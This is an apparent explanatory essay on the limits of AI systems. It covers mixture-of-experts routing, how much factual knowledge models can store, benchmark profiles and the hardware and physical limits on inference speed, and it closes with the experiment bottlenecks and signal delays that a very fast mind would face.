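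In an ordinary layer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network, the part of the layer that contains the neurons described above. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with several separate networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the calculation. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix to get one score, h, for each of the N experts. It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

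$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j(x)}}$$

The layer keeps only the k experts with the highest weights, a set called T. It runs the token through each of these and adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Suppose four experts get scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the layer runs only the first two experts, and its output is 0.64 times the first result plus 0.24 times the second. Some designs rescale these two weights so that they add up to 1.

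Each layer has its own router, which chooses among that layer's experts. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, has 16 layers with 64 experts each and activates eight per layer for each token. Each token therefore passes through 128 of the model's 1,024 experts, and the next token may use a different set.

Without intervention, routers tend to send nearly all inputs to a few experts, and the rest get too little training to become useful. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, a technique called load balancing.

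The design is attractive because a model can store a lot without using all its parameters on every token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a model that had 32 experts per layer and used 8.8% of its parameters at a time. An ordinary model of the same total size could store only 1.3 times as much. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model with experts would hold about 190 gigabytes of facts and use 88 billion parameters per token.

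Li found a similar pattern in published models by asking 201 of them some 1,300 factual questions, ranging from the well known to the very obscure. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total size accounted for 67% of the variation in scores, and the number of parameters active per token accounted for 41%.

### What the experts specialise in

Several studies from 2026 found that a model's experts don't divide neatly by subject, with one for law and another for chemistry, as their name suggests. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted exam questions into nine subject areas and recorded which experts three models used for them. In each layer they examined closely, the same two to five experts took a large share of the routing weight in almost every area, reaching 70.5% in one layer. However, by default they recorded the router's choice only at the last token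 of each question. This could exaggerate the overlap, because the end of a multiple-choice question may look much the same in law as in biology.

They also switched off these shared experts, one layer at a time, in a model that normally answered 39% of the questions correctly. In the layers they highlight, accuracy fell to between 3% and 12%, and the model left more than a third of the questions unanswered. The experts clearly matter, but the researchers did not systematically compare these results with the effect of switching off other experts that the model uses equally often.

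Other experts perform very narrow tasks. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used a language model to describe hundreds of experts based on the passages where each had the strongest effect. One completes the endings of chemical names, such as "-amine". Another closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. A few resemble subject specialists, including one for patents and legal citations and one for the administrative geography of Iran. To check the descriptions, the researchers wrote new sentences that should activate a particular expert. When the sentences were written for other experts, the router did not select that expert at all in 80% of cases.

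Lasy and colleagues found that experts handle several unrelated topics. For each expert, they identified the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted the features into about 50 topics. An expert that handled a single topic would have all 20 features in it, while 20 features picked at random would cover about 16.6 topics. On average, an expert's features covered 11.3 topics in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B. Lasy and colleagues suggest that superposition explains this, because an expert that handles two unrelated topics seldom has to handle both at once. Load balancing may also contribute, since a batch of text about few topics still has to be spread over all the experts.

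The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to. Herbst and colleagues described each expert from its 20 strongest passages, which would show its most distinctive job but could miss weaker ones. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) adds that routing follows the geometry of the vectors and need not reflect subject expertise. The router only multiplies a vector by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors tend to go to the same experts whatever the text is about.

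Zhou and colleagues looked for subject knowledge in individual neurons instead. In each of six models, they picked the 6.25% of neurons with the largest effect on a given kind of text, such as medicine, mathematics or code. When they repeated this with new text of the same kind, 58–74% of the neurons were the same. Between different kinds of text the overlap was 15–24%, still more than twice what chance would produce. So the models have neurons that specialise by subject, but these are spread over many experts that also do other work.

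Mixed experts may not be the best design, however. In *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), which used small models trained on clearly separate subjects, a router that assigned experts by subject did better than every learned router in the comparison. Real text is harder to divide by subject. A malpractice case, for example, involves both medicine and law.

### Evidence for a general factor

AI models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, usually do well on others. This suggests that their skills share something, since otherwise a model's score in law would not help predict its score in chemistry. Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores and called the common component a general factor.

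Factor analysis measures how much of the variation such a component explains. Suppose many models take ten tests and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7. The largest common component of the correlation table then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.7)/10, or 73%, of the variation in scores. The remaining 27% comes from chance and from strengths in particular subjects. If the correlation were 0.3, the common component's share would fall to 37%.

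A related method, benchmark stitching, puts models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. It gives each model an ability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness s, and predicts the model's score as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(c-d)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. If its ability is one point higher and s is 2, it should score 88%. A computer adjusts all the values until the predictions fit the known scores as closely as possible. Tests that models have in common link the results into a single scale. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach for its Capabilities Index, and Genewein and colleagues call benchmark stitching a sound framework for extrapolating from varied models and tests. However, a single number per model can't represent its particular strengths and weaknesses, so any unevenness shows up as prediction error.

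A strong general factor also doesn't show that one mechanism produces all the skills. Developers who spend more on a model usually improve its law, chemistry and programming skills together, which would make the scores correlate even if the skills were separate inside the network. A sample with both tiny and enormous models will also show a stronger general factor than a sample of close competitors.

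Across the 93 open models Li tested, which had between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in factual scores. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. Li discarded about 15% of the candidate questions because a larger reference model had failed where a smaller one had succeeded, which probably strengthens the relationship between size and score.

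According to research that Li cites, the size a model needs for a given level of general ability halves about every three and a half months. If the same were true of factual knowledge, models of a fixed size would have gained about 15 points a year on Li's test. They gained about 1.6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li concludes that developers can compress methods of reasoning into fewer parameters, but not facts such as the year a contest began.

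Experiments on network design support the same conclusion. Some models run a token through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports earlier findings that this does not increase storage and that it helps reasoning more than memorisation. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) mentions a study of artificial tasks in which one attention layer, which lets tokens exchange information, was enough for memorisation, while reasoning needed two or three. A model's scores therefore seem to depend on at least two things, how much it has stored and how well it can process information. The two often rise together because both tend to increase with model size.

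### Jagged profiles in current models

Among models released up to mid-2026, a ranking by factual recall can differ a lot from a ranking by release date or reasoning ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had one of the best results on Li's test, with 82.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%. But GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 that does not reason at length before it answers, scored 77.2%, ahead of the newer GPT-5.4, with 72.3%, and of Claude Opus 4.8, with 61.9%.

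Some of the differences come from the models' policies on when to answer. The later Claude Opus models decline more often when they are unsure, and Li's scoring treats a refusal the same as a wrong answer. A model that guesses will therefore do better than a cautious one with the same knowledge. The order could change on a test that penalized wrong answers more than refusals.

Extra reasoning also helps unevenly. Li compared 30 models with and without a mode that lets them think at length before answering. The mode improved 18 of them, and the changes ranged from a gain of 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a loss of 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It helped most with moderately obscure facts and had no effect on the most obscure. Thinking can help a model recall a fact only if the model learned it in training.

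Models can have very different success rates on questions that look almost identical. They correctly answer nearly all of Li's easiest questions, but even the strongest models get only 22–28% of the most obscure group right, and some of those correct answers are lucky guesses. Both groups include simple questions about dates and places. A local historian could easily beat a leading model on the founding year of a small museum, even though the model would beat the historian at most other things.

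The contrast is even sharper with research work. Genewein and colleagues list recent results from frontier AI, including claimed refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a claimed proof about the equations of fluid flow, and nearly a thousand security flaws found in the Linux kernel. Most people would rank such work among the hardest tasks and remembering when a museum opened among the easiest.

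### Specialist and general models

A model that trains on only one subject has an advantage in memory. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by mixing useful biographies with "junk" text that contained seven times as many tokens as the biographies. When the models saw each useful fact 100 times, the junk cut their capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures, it cut that capacity by a factor of only 1.3. Broad training therefore does the most harm to a model's memory of facts that are rare in the training set, which are often the facts a specialist needs.

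But the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 when the researchers put a marker in front of every useful text. The models learned by themselves that marked text was worth remembering. For text from the internet, the website's name could serve as the marker, so a general model can recover much of the specialist's advantage if its developers label their sources.

General models have taken over much work in mathematics and programming that might have seemed to need a specialist. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in one batch and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In medicine, they cite a system in which AI agents propose and compare hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. These results show that broad models can do expert work, but not how much breadth helps or hurts, because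 they don't include a specialist model of the same size and cost attempting the same task.

Many of the strongest results also depend on a narrow tool. One example is the proof checker Lean. Another is the program that scored every candidate from the language models in the 2025 work on faster matrix multiplication. The general model supplies ideas, and the tool rejects those that fail. This works well where a computer can check answers quickly, as in much of mathematics and programming. That is less often possible in medicine, where checking an answer may require a clinical trial.

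Protein structure is the clearest case for a separate system. AlphaFold outputs positions in three-dimensional space, and an ordinary language model has no built-in support for producing these. A general model can call AlphaFold when it needs a structure, as a person uses a calculator, and then use the result to plan an experiment.

Fine-tuning makes more sense when a model already has the necessary skills but uses them unreliably. A hospital that wants every discharge letter in the same format could fine-tune a small model on its own letters. The computation needed to run a model grows roughly with the number of parameters active per token, so a 7-billion-parameter model would need less than a tenth of the computation of a model that uses 88 billion. But the small model would have stored far fewer facts, and it could fail on a patient with an unusual condition that the larger model would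 recognise.

Fine-tuning can also change what a model appears to know. NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B scored as well on Li's test as an average open model with about 490 billion parameters, seven times its size. Li attributes this to heavy post-training. The extra training can't have added parameters, so it probably made the model better at retrieving what it had stored, or more willing to guess.

Looking up facts that are rare or change often is usually better than training a larger model. A tenfold increase in size added only about two points on Li's most obscure questions, while a database entry needs only to be correct and easy to find. A pharmacy system should get today's list of recalled drugs from a database, because a model's training can't include recalls issued after it ends.

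### Whether one model can hold every field

Storage estimates for textbook knowledge don't support the common objection that a universal expert, with deep mastery of every field, would need far more parameters than any one model could have. Suppose an expert's knowledge fills 1,000 books of 100,000 words each, at a generous ten bits per word. That makes a billion bits per field, so a trillion parameters storing 2 bits each could hold 2,000 fields, even if no two fields shared a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that all of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into 7 billion parameters.

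This estimate may be too low, since it amounts to less than one bit per word. A study that Li cites gives a much higher figure for a different collection, estimating that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database about people, places and things, if it saw each fact 100 times. Li estimates that several leading models have more than a trillion parameters, with a best guess of 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 and an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. So a model of current size could perhaps hold a database like Wikidata, with limited space left for everything else.

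The objection is stronger if mastery includes every detail that some specialist remembers. Li's trend implies that a model would have to grow tenfold for each further 16 points, and the gain on the most obscure facts is much smaller. A model also needs to see each fact about 1,000 times to store facts at the full 2 bits per parameter, but a rare side effect may appear in only three medical papers. Developers can rewrite such material many times, as Allen-Zhu and Li did when they had a language model write 40 versions of each biography, but they would need to know in advance which facts to rewrite.

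Expertise also requires judgement, such as a surgeon's ability to recognise when a textbook procedure is wrong for a particular patient, and nobody has measured how many parameters this takes. Skills seem to compress better than facts, however, and experts in different fields have a great deal in common. A single model needs only one copy of the language, arithmetic and common sense that separate specialists would each need. Existing networks also have some spare capacity. Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of the expert neurons from six models, which kept on average 91–98% of their performance.

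A model that stores only the core of each field can look up the rest if it can detect when its knowledge is incomplete. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease can still search a database for its symptoms, but only after noticing that they don't fit any familiar illness. The model's parameters therefore have to hold enough of every field for it to form the right query.

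## How fast a single line of thought can run

A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, however many fields it has mastered. The leading models of 2026 write about 15 to 150 times as fast as a person reads. Writers who imagine superhuman specialists often expect them to think thousands or millions of times faster than people, because transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, but switching speed has little to do with how fast these models write.

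### Transistors and neurons

According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom expects digital minds to have components that are ten million times faster than neurons and could exchange signals about two million times faster. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* makes a more cautious estimate. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If a machine needed 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike, then at a billion operations a second it could produce a million spikes a second, or 10,000 times the neuron's rate.

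The page doesn't claim that 1,000 operations would reproduce a real neuron in detail. It also leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, but says it would be surprising if that computation took well over a thousand further sequential steps.

But the estimate assumes that every simulated neuron has its own circuits. Brains work roughly this way, since each connection sits where the brain uses it and billions can be active at once. An AI chip instead stores the model's parameters in memory and moves them to a much smaller number of shared arithmetic circuits. At 400 tokens per second, each token takes 2.5 milliseconds. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second completes almost four million cycles in that time and spends most of them waiting for data.

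### What happens during one token

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so the speed of the arithmetic limits how fast it reads. When it writes, it needs each token before it can compute the next. *SiFAR* (2026) explains that the hardware has to load the parameters from memory again for each token.

For a small model on one chip, the time per token is roughly the size of the model divided by the memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read per second. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 14 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's A100 chip reads about 2,039 GB per second, so reading all the parameters once takes about 7 ms, which limits the model to about 145 tokens per second. The chip's arithmetic circuits could handle roughly 10,000 tokens per second, so they are idle almost all the time.

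The same division gives the maximum speed of a language model on a phone. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) considers a model with 8 billion parameters of half a byte each, on a phone whose memory delivers about 77 GB per second. The model can generate at most about 19 tokens per second, however fast the phone's processor is.

Operators spread larger models over many chips, so that each chip reads only its own share of the parameters. The chips then have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and none can continue until the combined result arrives. The time per token becomes approximately

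$$t \approx \frac{S}{B} + L \times k \times d$$

where S is the number of bytes the chips read for each token, B is their combined memory bandwidth, L is the number of layers, k is the number of synchronizations per layer, and d is the delay for each synchronization.

Suppose a model uses 100 GB of parameters per token and runs on 16 chips that each read 4 terabytes (TB) per second. Their combined bandwidth is 64 TB per second, so reading the parameters takes about 1.6 ms per token. If the model has 100 layers with two synchronizations each, and each synchronization takes 5 microseconds, synchronization adds another 1 ms. The total is just under 2.6 ms per token, or about 390 tokens per second.

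The formula leaves out arithmetic because it usually overlaps with reading and finishes sooner. With one byte per parameter, the example model needs about 200 billion operations per token. Sixteen chips, each performing 2.25 quadrillion operations a second, would finish them in about 0.006 ms.

S also includes the model's stored intermediate results for every token in its context, which it must read to write each new one. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia, puts these at 15.75 GB for one user of Llama 405B, an open model from Meta, at a context of 64,000 tokens. The same amount would slow the example machine from 390 to about 356 tokens per second, so a long line of thought gradually slows as it grows.

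### Why more chips stop helping

Doubling the number of chips in the example would halve the reading time but leave the 1 ms of delays in place, so the speed would rise from 390 to 561 tokens per second. Even with unlimited bandwidth, it could not exceed 1,000 tokens per second.

In practice, the delays also grow with the number of chips. In *Inference economics of language models*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) therefore found that each model has a number of chips beyond which adding more slows it down. In a simple version of his calculation, Llama 3 70B runs fastest on 26 Nvidia H100 chips, at 234 tokens per second.

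In an Nvidia study, Davies and colleagues calculated a maximum of about 2,100 tokens per second for a model of the same size on 128 chips. They assumed somewhat faster memory and many more chips than Erdil did, but the largest difference is in the delays. They allowed 1.5 µs per synchronization, citing latencies that fast chips with small networks have achieved. Erdil started from the delays in Nvidia's existing communication software, and his figures imply about 8 µs per synchronization at the best number of chips. Over a whole token, the chips wait about 2.6 ms in Erdil's calculation and less than 0.4 ms in the Nvidia study. A large model's maximum speed therefore depends heavily on whether engineers can make such short delays standard.

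The number of layers matters for the same reason. Layers add to serial depth, the number of steps that must run one after another because each needs the previous step's result. In Erdil's approximation for large models, doubling the number of layers doubles the time per token. Doubling the width of every layer adds three times as many parameters as doubling the number of layers, but increases the time per token by only about 60%, because the chips can share the work within a layer.

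### Measured speeds and human speeds

In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed GPT-6 Astra at 58 to 79 tokens per second, depending on how much reasoning the user requested, and Claude Opus 5.5 at 79 to 97. Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the highest capability score, generated 83.

Special hardware can run much faster. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a post published by Cerebras, reports up to 750 tokens per second for an OpenAI model on Cerebras chips. *Hot Chips 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports an independent measurement of 3,431 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX system. In that test the system handled one request at a time, which maximizes speed per user.

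An adult reads silently at about 240 words per minute and speaks at about 150. If a token is three quarters of a word, these speeds compare as follows:

| System | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Times reading speed | Times speaking speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 79 | 3,600 | 15 | 24 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 97 | 4,400 | 18 | 29 | Artificial Analysis |
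| Example machine above | 390 | 17,600 | 73 | 117 | Calculation |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | 33,800 | 141 | 225 | Er |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 154,000 | 643 | 1,029 | Tom's Hardware |

Measured in words per minute, the leading models are in the same range as Amodei's estimate for powerful AI, 10 to 100 times human speed. But words per minute is a poor measure of thinking speed. It understates how fast models take in information, since they process prompts in parallel and, as Genewein and colleagues note, can read several books in seconds. It can also overstate how fast they solve problems, because a model may write thousands of words to reach a conclusion that a person sees at once.

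The time a model takes to finish a task is a better comparison. Artificial Analysis also measures the wait before an answer begins. For GPT-6 Astra, the wait was about 4 seconds at medium effort and 237 seconds at maximum effort, and the extra time raised its score on the site's capability index from 51 to 57. Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort took 644 seconds to begin its answer, long enough to write about 47,000 words of reasoning at its measured speed. If an expert would need an hour for the same question, the model would finish less than six times faster, although it writes 29 times faster than the expert speaks.

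Agents also spend time on things other than writing tokens, such as running programs and waiting for websites. Suppose an agent spends 54 minutes of an hour-long task writing tokens and the other 6 minutes running tests. If it writes tokens ten times faster, the task takes 11.4 minutes, so the agent finishes only about five times faster.

Cerebras's own tests fit this pattern. Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast writes 11 times faster than Claude Fable 5, but it finished the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, only seven times faster, in about 11 hours instead of 78. The two models may have written different amounts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed. In a cleaner test of two versions of the same OpenAI model, the fast version finished a set of professional tasks 5.6 times faster than the standard one.

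### Speed, cost and the number of instances

Most services run well below the speeds their hardware could reach because operators group requests into batches. Running a model for one user leaves nearly all of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. With a batch, the chip can use each parameter it reads for many requests before reading the next one.

Erdil calculates the best batch size for the simplest case, a model on one chip with short contexts. If the model has N parameters of p bytes each, reading them takes pN/B seconds. The arithmetic for a batch of b requests takes 2Nb/C seconds, where C is the number of operations the chip can perform per second. The two times are equal when

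$$b = \frac{pC}{2B}$$

N cancels out, so the best batch size depends on the chip and the number of bytes per parameter, but not on the size of the model. For an H100 with one byte per parameter, it is about 300. Up to that point, adding a user costs almost nothing and slows nobody down. Beyond it, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters, so every user waits longer and the cost per token stops falling.

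With many chips, a larger batch also means more data to pass between them, so a fast service has to keep its batches small. Erdil estimates that an efficient service would run Llama 3.1 405B at 61 tokens per second for $1.31 per million tokens. The highest speed in his model is 122 tokens per second, with 48 chips serving a single request. At his price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $220 per million tokens, nearly 170 times as much for twice the speed.

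A small loss of speed achieves most of this saving. In simulations, Davies and colleagues found that slowing Llama 3 70B from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second per user produced nearly 30 times as many tokens for the same energy, at least with short contexts.

The same hardware can thus support a few fast specialists or many slow ones. In the Nvidia study, a system of 128 chips can run one instance of the open model DeepSeek-V3 at 661 tokens per second. The system can also produce 1.5 million tokens per second in total at only 17 per user, which implies almost 90,000 instances at once. Each of these would still write about five times faster than a person speaks. An operator would choose the many slow instances for a problem that divides easily and the single fast one for a long chain of reasoning.

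A mixture of experts complicates the choice, because different requests need different experts. If the router picks one eighth of the experts for each token, a single request reads one eighth of them per layer. Ten unrelated requests together would read about 74% of them on average. The batch is still cheaper than ten separate runs, but each user loses some of the design's speed advantage.

### Larger models and slower thought

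Larger models write more slowly, but the slowdown is less than proportional to their size because operators can spread them over more chips. Erdil's rule of thumb is that the shortest possible time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters, at least for models that use all their parameters on every token. A model 100 times larger would be about ten times slower. The rule fits published results for Google's PaLM models, where the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at least 4, 13 and 32 ms per token.

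The speed of a mixture-of-experts model depends mainly on how many parameters it uses per token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion per token and writes 78.1 tokens per second, according to *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*, a news item from August 2026. The example machine could read those 49 billion parameters, at one byte each, in less than 0.8 ms, but at the measured speed each token takes almost 13 ms. Batching and less powerful hardware could each account for part of the difference.

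Speculative decoding lets users run a large model faster. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, since it can process existing text in parallel. A rule for accepting or rejecting each drafted token ensures that any given output is as likely as if the large model had written it alone.

For example, the small model drafts four tokens, and the large model has an 80% chance of accepting each one. At the first rejection, the large model supplies its own token and discards the rest of the draft. Each round then yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 tokens on average, or about 2.95. If the small model takes a tenth as long per token, a round takes 1.4 times as long as one pass of the large model, so the pair writes about 2.1 times as fast as the large model alone. In Erdil's full calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, the speed also doubled at a similar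 cost. But the method works less well on unusual or difficult passages, where the small model guesses wrong more often.

Chip designers can also avoid slow reads from external memory by keeping all the parameters on the chips. The 256 chips in the Groq 3 LPX system can together read 40 million GB per second from their own memory, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, the system could read a 31-billion-parameter model in about 1 µs. But in the independent test it took about 290 µs per token, so nearly all the time must have gone to something other than reading parameters, such as passing results between chips. Each chip holds only about half a gigabyte, so a large mixture-of-experts model would need more than a thousand of them.

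If human thought runs at the pace of speech, a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster, as in the transistor estimate above, would have to write about 33,000 tokens per second, or one every 30 µs. With 100 layers and two synchronizations per layer, it could spend at most 0.15 µs on each synchronization, even if reading took no time. A single signal between neighbouring chips in the Groq system takes 0.35 µs, more than twice that long.

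Davies and colleagues conclude that hardware can easily reach 2,000 tokens per second for each user, but that exceeding 10,000 will require smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms. Nvidia has since claimed 10,996 for the 31-billion-parameter model, a figure Tom's Hardware describes as self-reported. This is consistent with the study's conclusion because that model is less than a tenth the size of Llama 405B. A future model could also solve problems faster at the same token rate if it needed fewer tokens for each one.

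### Physical floors

Genewein and colleagues list two physical limits on computation that would bind even a superintelligence. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing information. A circuit that resets a bit to 0 destroys the record of whether it held a 0 or a 1, and it has to release some heat in exchange. The smallest possible amount is

$$E = kT \ln 2$$

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit.

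An H100 uses about 700 watts and performs up to 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> eight-bit operations per second, so each operation takes about 3.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules. This is more than 100 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But an ordinary circuit erases perhaps several hundred bits per operation, so a fairer estimate of the gap is a factor of a few hundred thousand. Circuits that avoid erasing information could in principle go below the limit, though nobody has built a competitive computer that way.

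Landauer's principle restricts speed only indirectly, through the power supply and the cooling. Bremermann's limit restricts it directly, by combining Einstein's relation between mass and energy with the quantum relation between energy and frequency. For a computer of mass m, the maximum rate is

$$R = \frac{mc^2}{h}$$

where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. One kilogram of matter could process at most about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second. An AI chip with a mass of a kilogram, doing 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on a few hundred bits each, processes less than 10<sup>18</sup>. It falls short of the limit by a factor of about 10<sup>32</sup>.

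No practical design could come close to Bremermann's limit, because it is calculated as if all the energy in the computer's mass took part in the computation. Nearly all the mass of a real chip is in atomic nuclei, which do no computing. Landauer's limit is much closer to what real circuits achieve, but they need far more than the minimum energy to switch quickly and reliably, and moving a bit along a wire can take more energy than computing with it.

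These limits also apply to arithmetic, which isn't what holds back a single line of thought. In the example above, the chips finish their calculations in 0.006 ms and then wait for memory and for each other, so even infinitely fast arithmetic would leave the speed at 390 tokens per second. Memory bandwidth and synchronization have improved more gradually. Erdil estimates that each new generation of Nvidia chips raises the speed at a given cost by about 25%, so a tenfold gain would take about ten generations. Specialized chips and speculative decoding have brought larger jumps, but signals still have to travel between chips, and the delay grows once a system extends beyond a single rack.

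### What fast thinking cannot hurry

A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human would experience a one-day experiment as a wait of nearly three years. *Superintelligence 5* mentions Bostrom's suggestion that such a mind might cope with a slow outside world partly by being very small or by living in a virtual world. This would help with tasks such as mathematics and programming. But Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments nobody can simulate precisely enough have to run in the physical world, in real time.

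Thinking can speed up some physical processes more than others. A chemist can speed up a reaction with heat or a catalyst, and a superintelligence might find a better catalyst, but too much heat destroys many products. A clinical trial that measures how many patients survive for five years must run for at least five years after the last patient joins. An advanced computer chip spends roughly three months or more in the factory, so a design error found only in the finished chip can delay the project by another three months.

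A project might need one year of thinking and three years of waiting for experiments. If the researchers think 100 times faster, the thinking takes less than four days, but the project still takes just over three years. Thinking a million times faster would save less than four more days.

The usual reply is that a superintelligence would use its extra thinking to reduce the number of experiments it needs. Better design can save a lot of time. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus, and a laboratory can run ten tests a day. Testing every sample separately could take 100 days. The laboratory could instead give each sample a ten-digit binary number and mix one pool for each digit position, containing a little of every sample with a 1 in that position. The infected sample's number has a 1 wherever the pool tests positive and a 0 everywhere else, so the laboratory can identify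 it in one day, provided that the test can still detect the virus after mixing.

Researchers can also save time by using more materials, much as speculative decoding uses extra computation to gain speed. If three experiments take a month each, and each yes-or-no result determines the next experiment, running them in order takes three months. A laboratory could instead finish in one month by running the first experiment, two versions of the second and four of the third at the same time, which covers every possible result. This would require seven experiments instead of three, and ten successive steps would require 1,023. The method also fails if a later experiment needs something that an earlier one produces, such as a new strain of mice.

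A medical trial can finish sooner if it measures an early sign of success, such as a tumour shrinking within months, instead of survival after years. But researchers first have to show that the early sign predicts survival, which also takes long trials. A side effect that appears only after ten years may have no early sign.

Simulation can replace some experiments. Car makers crash many virtual cars for every real one, because they understand the physics of bending metal and can check their programs against years of crash tests. Nobody understands the human body nearly as well. Genewein and colleagues give living organisms, economies and societies as examples of systems that may be hard to simulate precisely. They add that large simulations also take time, though less on faster computers. A superintelligence could build better simulations than people can, but it would need measurements to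 build them and more measurements to check them.

Suppose better design halves the three years of experiments in the project above, and simulation then replaces half of the rest. With thinking 100 times faster, the project would take about nine months instead of four years. Nearly all of that time would be spent waiting for experiments, so even instantaneous thought would save less than four more days.

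## Signal delay across a large system

A fast mind whose parts are far apart has to wait for messages between them, as well as for experiments. The faster each part runs, the more thinking it does during that wait. A larger system can hold more specialists and a faster one can finish sooner, but a system that becomes both larger and faster is harder to run as a single mind.

### The largest distance for one step of thought

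Suppose a step of human thought, such as recognising a word, takes t seconds. A system that thinks s times faster completes the same step in t/s seconds. In that time, a signal with speed v covers a distance of

$$d = \frac{v\,t}{s}$$

Light in an optical fibre travels at about 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> metres per second. If each step takes 0.1 seconds, a mind at human speed could stretch over 20,000 km, which is halfway around the Earth. A 1,000-fold speed-up reduces this to 20 km, and a million-fold speed-up reduces it to 20 m. If one part has to send a query and receive the answer within the same step, the signal travels both ways and these distances fall to 10 km and 10 m.

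Sandberg (1999) gives 30,000 km as the limit for a human-like digital mind at normal speed in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*. His figure is higher because he assumes signals travel at the speed of light in empty space. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, he uses a tenth of that speed for signals on a chip. The table below also uses a tenth for the chip, but uses the speed of light in fibre for the other distances on Earth and in empty space for the Moon.

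| Distance | One-way delay | Equivalent wait at 1,000 times human speed | Steps of thought during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a chip (3 cm) | 1 nanosecond | 1 microsecond | 0.00001 |
| Across a data centre (500 m) | 2.5 microseconds | 2.5 milliseconds | 0.025 |
| Across a continent (4,000 km) | 20 milliseconds | 20 seconds | 200 |
| Halfway around the Earth (20,000 km) | 0.1 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | 1,000 |
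| Earth to Moon (384,400 km) | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes | 13,000 |

Real connections are slower, since cables take detours and routers need time to forward each message.

The formula is also generous, because it allows only one message per step. A brain's faster fibres can carry a signal from one side to the other many times in 0.1 seconds. The two-million-fold advantage in signal speed that Bostrom expects for digital minds would help, but the wider the machine, the less that advantage could speed up its thinking. A machine as wide as a brain could think two million times faster with the same relative delays. A machine 2,000 times wider, or about 200 m across, could think only 1,000 times faster. By this stricter standard, a single mind at 1,000 times human speed could span a data centre but not a city.

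### Computers the size of planets

Sandberg measures the problem with a ratio:

$$S = \frac{\text{length}}{\text{signal speed} \times \text{time per step}}$$

S is the number of steps that a part completes while a signal crosses the system. Sandberg puts S at about 1 for the human brain, assuming a length of 10 cm, signals at 100 metres per second and neurons that take a millisecond per cycle. An ordinary microprocessor in 1999 had an S between 0.001 and 0.01, so signal delay hardly slowed it, but he noted that the problem was growing. Markov (2014) reported in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that a clock cycle had become far too short for a signal to cross a whole chip. At 5 billion cycles per second, even light in empty space covers only 6 cm per cycle, and signals in wires are slower.

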